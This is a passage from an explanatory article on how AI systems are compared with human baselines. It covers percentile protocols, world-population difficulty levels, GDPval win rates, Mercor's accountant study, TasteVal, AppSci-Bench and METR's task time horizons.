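Giving people and AI the same tools is difficult. Google DeepMind's researchers would test the whole AI system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people use the system as a whole. But if a test of historical knowledge allows web search, it measures searching instead of memory. The AGI score rules out search as a substitute for knowledge. Google DeepMind's researchers say the choice of tools should depend on the test, but ask at a minimum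 that people get whatever tools the AI gets.

They describe three hypothetical results:

- A system scores below the sample's median in at least one faculty. It has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real-world work.
- A system scores above the median in all ten. It matches the abilities of at least half the sample and would probably do well in many real-world settings.
- A system reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. It can match almost anyone in the sample on anything tested, though the researchers want further checks before anyone draws conclusions from this.

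Few people would achieve the middle result, which requires reaching the median in all ten faculties. If scores in these faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the true share is higher, but it must be far below half. A system that passes this test is therefore more evenly capable than a typical adult. Even fewer people, perhaps nobody in the sample, would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

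### Three sources of uncertainty

Under the proposal, evaluators should quantify the uncertainty in every result. One of the three causes of uncertainty it lists is task quality, which includes how good the prompts are and how varied the tasks are. For example, a better prompt raised GPT-4 from the 64th to the 87th percentile.

Another problem is poor construct validity, including contamination. If a test of attention partly measures reading, adding more questions of the same kind would shrink the error bar without correcting the mistake.

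The last is randomness in the AI's answers, since the same system can give different answers to the same question. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly each time has only a 77% chance of getting it right five times in a row. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this problem called Humanity's First Exam. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model can have a high percentile on hard questions and still get simple ones wrong some of the time.

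The size of the human sample also matters, especially near the top. If a system beats all 100 people in a sample, as much as 3% of the population could still be better than it, at 95% confidence. To support a claim to the 99th percentile, it would have to beat everyone in a sample of about 300. The researchers chose the 99th percentile over the stricter test of beating the sample's best performer because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. However, their illustration of the third result shows a system above the best performer in every faculty.

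### Why the 99th percentile is not expert level

A representative sample of adults contains few experts in any one field. Suppose one adult in 250 is a doctor and evaluators test 1,000 adults on medical problems. The sample will include about four doctors. An AI system at the 99th percentile would outscore 990 of the 1,000 people, but all the doctors could be among the ten who outscored it.

Most of the other 996 people would be guessing, so beating them is little evidence that the system can practise medicine. Evaluators would need to test a few hundred doctors to compare the system with them, and it might then rank anywhere from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The comparison group also affected GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam, which fell from the 62nd among first-time takers to the 45th among those who passed. That drop was fairly small because nearly everyone who takes the bar exam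 has studied law.

The protocol's basic faculties also differ from expertise. A surgeon with years of training in particular operations may have ordinary memory and attention. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* therefore recommends testing a system on the work it will do before deployment, and acknowledges that the link between each faculty and real-world performance still needs evidence.

### The data so far

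Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a percentile profile of any real system under this protocol. Its researchers consider existing benchmarks inadequate for the purpose because many are public and there are large gaps in coverage.

To fill the gaps, the company launched a contest on Kaggle, its data science competition platform, alongside *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The contest offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes GAUGE, one of the four grand-prize winners. GAUGE tests whether a model that is unsure of an answer declines to give it, instead of expressing doubt and answering anyway. The team tested eight AI models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, and the announcement mentions no human participants. A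 test like this could supply the tasks for the protocol, but someone would still have to recruit the adults to take it.

The closest thing to a real profile comes from an older test, the widely used Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of it to six models from 2023 and 2024 in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and compared them with the published results for people. The scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Several of the researchers also worked on Google DeepMind's protocol.

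Most of the models scored at or above the 98th percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 in verbal comprehension, three standard deviations above average, which is the 99.9th percentile. In perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and shapes, it scored 81, which is the 10th percentile. The other five models were below the 1st percentile.

The high working memory scores are doubtful, however. People taking the test must repeat a list of digits they have just heard. A language model has the whole list in its input while it answers, which is closer to reading the digits off a page. The model's percentile is calculated correctly, but the test probably does not measure the same ability in the model as in people.

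These results also show how quickly models can reach the top of a human scale. Several models got the maximum score of 150 in working memory, where the human version of the test stops at lists of eight or nine items. So Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder test, with 428 questions and lists of up to 1,600 items, and used it on newer models. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the odds of a correct answer rose more than fifty-fold, enough to take a model from getting half the questions right to getting 98% right. Models came close to mastering algebra puzzles written in words but improved much more slowly on the same kind of puzzle in pictures.

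The harder test solves the ceiling problem by comparing models with each other instead of with people, so its results have no human percentile.

### Levels on a world scale

Romero and colleagues try to keep the human comparison but remove the ceiling by giving each question a level, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If one person in 1,000 would succeed and the base B is 10, the level is −log₁₀(0.001) = 3. Some of the paper's formulas add half a level to every question, which would make this one 3.5 but leave the differences between levels unchanged.

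| Share of the world that would succeed | Level, with B = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

Someone who can do what only one in 100 people can do ranks less than one percentile point below someone who can do what only one in 100,000 can do. On the logarithmic scale they are three levels apart, which leaves room to distinguish a good student from a leading specialist.

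A level and a percentile measure different things. Imagine 100 questions from 100 different professions, each answerable by a different 1% of people. Every question is at level 2. Most people would get one question right or none, so a system that got 50 right would beat practically everyone. Its percentile would reflect the breadth of its knowledge, while the level of the questions reflects how rare each piece of knowledge is. The difference matters more for AI systems than for people because AI systems know a little about almost everything.

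The scale builds on ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), developed by researchers at Cambridge, Princeton, Microsoft and elsewhere. A language model reads each question and follows written rubrics to rate its demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings usually run from 0 to 5. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, the collection covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, evaluators can compare the questions' demands with which ones a model gets right to describe the model's strengths and predict how it will do on new tasks.

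A rating of 3 on ADeLe's attention scale may not be as rare among people as a 3 on its knowledge scale. ADeLe's rule of thumb was that each step up any scale meant a tenth as many people would succeed. Romero and colleagues set out to check this rule against human results.

### From test-takers to the world

They used five sources that record how many people answered each question correctly, and kept only questions that need no picture.

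| Source | Who took the test | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, a school survey | 15-year-old pupils in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS, a school survey of maths and science | Pupils aged about 10 and 14, from 30 countries in this sample | 300 |
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests | Mainly two groups of about 97,000 and 145,000 people, most of them young | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a British health study | 168,415 middle-aged and older adults | 13 |
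| ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for language models | 189 people in the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups resembles the world's population. Romero and colleagues ask a language model to adjust for the difference. One PISA question gives a formula for walking, n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a step in metres. Pupils have to find the walking speed of Bernard, whose steps are 0.80 metres long. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. 19% of pupils got it right.

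The prompt gives the language model the question, the 19% and a description of the pupils. The model must then estimate how likely a random person anywhere in the world in 2025 would be to succeed, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and so on. This estimate sets the question's level, with 10% giving level 1 and 5% giving level 1.3.

The world population includes babies and people with dementia, so its average is easy for AI to beat, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the world population works as a fixed unit, like the metre, and that researchers can place any narrower group on the same scale.

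### How good are the estimates?

Nobody knows the world's true success rate on any of these questions, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller extrapolation whose answer was already in the data. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with the range across the five models. The last column shows the error from using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate.

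| Test | Error with a language model | Error without one |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 | 6.8 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 | not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 | 12.9 |

On ICAR, the language models cut the error by between a third and a half. On TIMSS, the best model barely improved on the unadjusted subgroup rate, and three of the five did worse. The models were also worse at identifying which questions were harder. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. This comparison is rough because the two calculations covered different numbers of countries, but it gives little reason to trust the adjustment on school tests.

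Estimating a rate for the world's population is a much bigger step than estimating the whole sample's rate from a subgroup. The subgroup's results count toward the whole sample's rate, and both groups sat the same exam under similar conditions. The world's population includes billions of people who resemble nobody in the data.

The language models' estimates for the world population also differ widely. On the PISA questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differ from the pupils' actual success rates by 13 percentage points on average, while GPT-4.1's differ by 33. Some gap is expected, since 15-year-olds in school should do better at school questions than the average person. But the two models' estimates must differ from each other by at least 20 points on average, so at least one of the models is badly wrong.

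The errors also follow a pattern. Romero and colleagues sorted the countries in TIMSS into two clusters by how well the language models ranked the difficulty of questions in each country. In the cluster that includes the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the correlation was about 0.59. In the cluster that includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, no better than a random ranking. They consider this encouraging because the method fails predictably, where a country's culture or curriculum is far from what the models know best. But it is a serious problem for a scale named after the whole world, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method works.

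The scale is also less reliable for hard questions, because the logarithm magnifies small errors in low success rates. Suppose a language model's estimate is 3 percentage points too high. For a question that half the world can answer, the level changes only from 0.30 to 0.28. For a question that one person in 1,000 can answer, the estimate becomes 3.1% instead of 0.1%, and the level drops from 3 to 1.5. Human data cannot always reveal such errors. Among the 189 people who took ReliabilityBench, the lowest possible success rate above zero is one in 189, or about level 2.3. The top levels, where the scale would be most useful for comparing AI with experts, have the least evidence.

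### Different steps for different abilities

Romero and colleagues used the estimates to find a separate base for each of ADeLe's abilities. For attention, for example, they took the questions where attention was the highest or joint-highest demand, averaged the estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level, and fitted a straight line. If the line has slope m, the base is 10^m.

The slope for volume, which reflects how long a task would take a competent person, was 1.50, so the base is about 32. The base was 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and 1.6 for comprehension. Raising a question one level in volume therefore cuts the number of people who succeed to about a thirtieth, while raising it one level in comprehension still leaves more than 60% of them. A model at level 4 on both scales would be extraordinary at volume but fairly ordinary at comprehension. If these numbers are even roughly right,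 comparing a model's raw ADeLe levels across abilities is misleading.

Some of the fits are poor. For atypicality (how unusual a question is), the line explains only 12% of the variation in the averages. For social cognition, the line slopes downwards, so questions that ADeLe rates as more demanding tend to be easier for people. Romero and colleagues attribute this to too few examples at the higher levels.

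Language models also supplied both the demand ratings and the world success rates they were compared with. If the models' estimates of what people find difficult share the same errors, the ratings and success rates could agree and both be wrong. Giving a few dozen of the questions to random samples of adults in countries such as Indonesia, Egypt and Morocco would test this directly.

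## Professional work: AI and experts on the same tasks

Giving AI and professionals the same piece of work and marking the results compares them more directly than exams do, because passing the bar exam is different from practising law. Mercor published such a study in October 2026. The AI did so much better than the people that the company considered withholding the results, fearing that readers would misinterpret them.

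### Mercor's accountants

Mercor hires professionals to write tasks and produce data for AI developers, and also sells ready-made data sets. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how the company hired 12 accountants to do four month-end closes, the monthly routine of checking and finalising a company's books. They had to find the right numbers in the files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Mercor calls them junior, though all were licensed and averaged about five and a half years of experience.

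The accountants scored about 37% on average, with individual scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. As recently as early 2025, the best models scored below the accountants' average.

The four tasks are shorter, well-defined versions of tasks from Mercor's APEX-Accounting benchmark, simplified so that one accountant could attempt them alone. Teams of experts had spent tens of hours building some of the originals, and one person could not complete those without similar time and help. Simplifying the tasks also made them much easier for the AI. On the full benchmark, Opus 5 scores 54.5% and the leader, Opus 5.5, scores 61.8%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

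Dividing 100 by 37 gives 2.7, but this doesn't mean that Opus 5 performs at 270% of an accountant's level, firstly because the marking turns small differences in care into large differences in score. The task writers had designed the original tasks to defeat AI models, with realistic traps that compound, so one overlooked number could ruin most of a table. As a rough illustration, suppose a result depends on ten steps. A person who gets each step right 90% of the time gets all ten right in 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰), while a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time gets all ten right in 99%. The model is only 11% more reliable at each step, but its final score is almost three times as high.

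The test also has a ceiling. Opus 5 got the maximum score, and several other recent models score at or near 100%, so all of them would be about "270% of an accountant" however much their abilities differ. For a perfect score, that percentage depends only on the human baseline. It would be 182% against the 55% average that the task writers expected from mid-level accountants, and about 111% against the best human scores of about 90%.

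The low human average was also expected, since the task writers had predicted 30% for juniors. Unlike in a real job, the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges that the tasks tested what models do best, such as searching through files and following detailed instructions, and left out client communication and deciding which questions to ask.

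Costs are easier to compare, because money has a true zero. Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each item on the marking scheme that it got right. The accountants cost $10.35 at the median US accountant's wage, or 49 times as much. Part of this gap comes from the accountants' low scores, since the cost per correct item includes the time they spent on items they got wrong. Without that effect, they would cost roughly 18 times as much as Opus 5.

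Mercor has a commercial interest in one of the study's conclusions. Barton argues that the most useful benchmarks will increasingly contain work that no single person could do, and building such tests takes teams of experts like the ones Mercor recruits. This interest is no reason to doubt the scores, but 12 people and four tasks are a small basis for a claim about junior accountants in general.

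### GDPval: asking professionals which work they prefer

A marking scheme with compounding traps can distort a comparison, and OpenAI's GDPval avoids one by asking professionals to choose between two finished pieces of work. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the starting point for choosing the tasks, as OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, selected them as follows:

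1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations.
3. They recruited people with at least four years of experience in each occupation, and 14 on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product by the expert.

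The full set has 1,320 tasks. The published win rates come from a public subset of 220, five per occupation, with a median working time of five hours.

To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked the unlabelled work of the expert and the AI, which took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because graders could sometimes recognise a model's style, and the name of xAI's Grok occasionally appeared in its work.

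OpenAI's headline figure combines wins, where the grader preferred the AI's work, and ties, where the grader thought the AI's work and the expert's were equally good. In September 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6%. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which contradicts their own figure. By April 2026 the numbers were much higher, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

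| Model | Wins or ties against experts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (September 2025) | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (April 2026) | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% |

OpenAI runs the test and makes the two highest-scoring models in the table, although a competitor's model came first in the original results. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, so even 84.9% is probably out of date.

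### What a 50% win rate means

If two equally good experts did the same tasks and graders never declared a tie, each would win about half the comparisons. We would therefore expect an AI that is as good as the experts to have a 50% win rate. But a 50% win rate can also come from quite different situations.

How ties are counted matters most. If graders prefer the AI's work in 30% of comparisons and the expert's in 50%, and call the other 20% ties, the AI has "won or tied" half the time, even though the expert won more often. Counting each tie as half a win would give the AI 40%. The AI equals the expert only if it wins as often as it loses, so a report should give wins and ties separately.

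A win rate also gives no information about the size of the wins and losses. An AI whose work is always almost identical to the expert's could score 50%, and so could one that is brilliant half the time and useless the other half. An employer would much prefer the first. Patwardhan and colleagues investigated this by asking other professionals to look again at the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost:

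- In nearly half of their ratings, GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker than the expert's.
- In about 29%, it was bad or worse, including about 3% where using it would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis.
- In 23%, the new graders disagreed with the original verdict and thought that GPT-5's work was better.

GDPval compares the AI's work with one expert's product per task, so a win rate of 85% does not mean that the AI outperforms 85% of professionals. Someone better than the expert who wrote the task might regularly beat the AI.

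The win rate is useful for estimating how much time AI could save. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if the result is not good enough. With w as the win rate, the expected time is:

Model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's answer took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate in this calculation is 39%. If the expert reviews every answer and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The expert therefore works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model, although GPT-5 produces its answer 90 times as fast as a person. With these figures, a model's win rate must exceed about 28% to save time, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the experts down.

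With GPT-5.5's 84.9% and everything else unchanged, the expert would work 2.3 times as fast. This estimate counts every tie as good enough to use and does not account for catastrophic mistakes.

### Graders who disagree

Two professionals who graded the same pair of products agreed 71% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so this is modest agreement for experts judging work in their own field.

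We can estimate how this affects the win rate. Suppose that one product in each pair really is better, there are no ties, and each grader independently identifies the better one with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For this to equal 0.71, q must be about 0.82, which means that each grader gets it wrong 18% of the time. The win rate we would measure is:

Measured rate = 0.82 × true rate + 0.18 × (1 − true rate)

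Grading errors pull every result towards 50%. A model whose work was truly better on 30% of tasks would appear to win 37%, and a model that was better on every task would appear to win only 82%. GPT-5.5's 84.9% is above this maximum, so this calculation can't hold for newer models. Ties raise their scores, and graders probably agree more often when one product is clearly better.

Some disagreement may also reflect taste. Graders considered style, layout and relevance as well as accuracy, and two competent lawyers may prefer different memos. When preferences differ this way, there is no true winner, and the win rate measures how often a randomly chosen professional would prefer the AI's version.

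More graders would reduce the random error but not a shared bias, such as a dislike of work that looks AI-generated. The number of tasks also limits precision. If we treat the 220 tasks as independent observations, the margin of error on the 47.6% is up to about 7 points either way, so Claude Opus 4.1 could have been level with the experts in 2025. Small gaps between models are also unreliable. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro, the premium version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard version.

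### Tests in which the worker must find the context

GDPval's requests include all the information needed to do the task. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* lists this as a limit on the test's realism, because professionals often have to work out what a client wants and where the relevant documents are. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

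SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, released the GDPx test on November 2, 2026, which includes this search in its tasks. The test covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, software, finance and law, and each task has a default time limit of eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance example in which a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the AI must find the facts it needs among roughly 2,000 files.

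Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% overall, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The fields have equal weight, so Opus 5.5 averaged about 15% across the other nine fields.

The 12% is only approximately the share of tasks completed, which is how news reports describe it. *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* (menow.fr) reports that some fields use pass-or-fail marking, others give partial credit, and the default score is an average over three attempts. The ranking also depends on what developers allow their models to do. SemiAnalysis found that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended). Without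 these three fields, GPT-6 Astra comes first.

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, found something similar in June 2026 with AA-Briefcase. Its 91 tasks are projects that would take several weeks, with information spread across thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. As with Mercor's accounting traps, this standard produces low scores because one missed detail is enough to fail.

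The 85% on GDPval comes from comparing AI with a person, while the 12% on GDPx is a mark against a fixed standard. Missing context probably explains some of the difference, but the two scores do not show that AI drops from above expert level to far below it when it has to find its own information, because the launch coverage of GDPx mentions no human score. Professionals working alone for eight hours might get 80% on GDPx, or 15%. Mercor's accountants averaged only 37% on tasks that the company had simplified for them, so a low AI score on a hard test does not show that people would do well on it.

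### TasteVal: from a naive floor to the best expert

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) builds its human baseline into its scale. It tests "experimental research taste", defined as skill at designing AI experiments and learning from the results. The model being tested describes each experiment to a second AI, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. Human experts worked with the same assistant in the same way, so differences in programming skill should not affect the comparison.

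There are eight tasks, such as training a small language model or selecting data to train one. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours in total and use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task.

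The performance score is human-normalised, with a deliberately naive solution as the floor and the best expert's result on the task as the human score. A model that matches the best expert gets 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of computing and the model matched that score with 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Because this is a ratio of hours, it is meaningful to call the model twice as efficient.

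Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 times the expert baseline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly from task to task. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their performance score has doubled only every 14.6 months. A likely reason is that scores rise slowly near the end of an attempt. A slightly better researcher may reach the expert's final score many hours earlier, which greatly increases the compute multiplier but barely changes the final score.

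The best expert's result is a harder baseline than the average, but it depends on how many experts take part. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline is typically the best of about three people. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.5 above. Recruiting more experts would therefore raise the baseline and lower every model's score, even if the experts were no more skilled. The comparison already puts the models at a disadvantage, because their multipliers average six attempts per task while the human baseline uses only the best result.

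Other choices favour the models. Jaffe and Sherburn treated Opus 5.5's refusal of one task as missing data instead of a failure. Every task also has a clear measure of success, which real research often lacks. When they withheld that measure on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts did not try the harder version, and their results might have dropped too.

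### When the experts use AI too

TasteVal's experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but Opus 4.8 wrote all their code. Their scores are therefore not an unaided human baseline, though this setup is probably close to how many AI researchers now work.

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, went further and let people use AI for everything. In their test, a model has to build an AI system for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices, and interview a simulated customer who reveals details only when asked. For the human baseline, two people attempted each of the seven tasks with a flexible four-hour limit and access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running Opus 4.8. The table compares the human scores, out of 100, with the average score of three systems that Opus 4.8 built on its own.

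| System to build | Two people using Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 99 and 99 | 72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 45 and 74 | 64 |
| Finding policy violations in documents | 43 and 66 | 35 |
| Making slides | 43 and 64 | 70 |
| Airline customer service | 56 and 68 | 61 |
| Answering questions about sales records | 51 and 70 | 65 |
| Bank customer service | 9 and 21 | 9 |

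Across the seven tasks, the people average about 58 and Opus 4.8 averages 54, which is 93% of the human baseline. If we use the better of the two human attempts on each task, as Jaffe and Sherburn would, the baseline rises to 66 and the model reaches 81% of it.

Neither percentage compares AI with human ability, because the people also used Opus 4.8. The gap between the columns reflects how much they added to the model, and they seem to have added most by asking questions. They got 83% of the relevant requirements out of the simulated customer, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best model. The gap is only a rough measure of the human contribution because the people used Claude Code, while the model worked in a harness that Srivastava and colleagues built, and the model's average includes only successful builds. With just two human attempts per task, one weak or strong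 participant could also change the result.

Mercor originally planned to measure how much AI improved its accountants' work, but dropped the plan because the models already scored 100% alone. On such a task, an accountant who submitted the AI's answer unchanged would also score 100%. Comparing the AI with AI-assisted accountants would then put it at "100% of human level" by construction.

An evaluator who says "human expert" has to state what help the expert had. Testing whether AI could replace a professional who works without it requires an unaided baseline. An employer whose staff already use AI needs to know whether they still improve the result, so the baseline should be people working with AI. The unaided baseline is becoming harder to measure, because evaluators must enforce a ban on tools that many professionals use every day, and people who have adapted to those tools may work unusually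 badly without them.

Human baselines set with AI assistance go out of date whenever the assistant improves. Srivastava and colleagues' participants used Opus 4.8, but in the same paper Opus 5 built better systems, scoring 55.7% against 39.9% on the benchmark's stricter main measure. The same people would probably have scored higher with Opus 5, and Opus 4.8 would then have looked further behind "human experts" even though its own performance was unchanged.

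## Time allowed: how the comparison shifts with task length

Evaluators also have to decide how long the AI and the people may work. AppSci-Bench allowed people about four hours per task, and TasteVal allowed up to 120. Other limits could have produced different percentages.

In November 2024, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks. An agent is a model that can run programs and work through many steps on its own. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

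The same agents therefore scored 400% or 50% of the human baseline, depending on the time limit, and would have scored exactly 100% at some limit in between. A claim such as "AI reaches 50% of expert level in machine-learning research" means little without the number of hours allowed.

Agents do well under short time limits partly because they work fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they work several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. A person may spend most of the first two hours understanding the problem. In RE-Bench, the human experts gained much more than the agents from the remaining 30 hours. Those agents date from 2024, and current models would probably hold their lead for longer.

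### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that reports task length as the result instead of setting it in advance. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Length is counted in human working time, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the AI does it.

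They calculated it in four steps:

1. They assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, including the seven from RE-Bench. The shortest take a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. They paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
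3. They ran each AI about eight times on every task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. On the RE-Bench tasks, a pass meant reaching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.
4. For each AI, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.

With logarithms in base 2, the curve is:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

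Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the AI's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 1/2.

Suppose an invented AI passes 85% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 65% on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. A computer tries different values of h and β until the curve comes as close as possible to these results, and ends up near h = 2 hours and β = 0.6. The curve then gives a probability for every length, including lengths that the test did not contain:

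| Human time for the task | Steps from the horizon | Probability that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 shorter | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 shorter | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 longer | 35% |
| 8 hours | 2 longer | 23% |

On the same curve, success reaches 80% about 2.3 halvings of task length below the 50% point, which takes the horizon from two hours to 24 minutes. So this AI has a horizon of two hours or 24 minutes, depending on how often we need it to succeed. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

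### The 2026 measurements

GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 later models with a larger set of 228 tasks, and the first five rows below come from those estimates. The last row is the estimate that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took from METR's chart in April.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
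|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the leading models' horizon doubled about every seven months. Counting only models since 2023, METR estimated in January that it doubled every 131 days, or a little over four months. The January figures are approximate because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.

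The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and five take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was still within range, at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

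There is even less human data for the long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, because having four professionals attempt a single 16-hour task takes 64 hours of paid work, and some of them will fail. As a result, "human time" is mostly someone's judgement at the task lengths the best models now reach.

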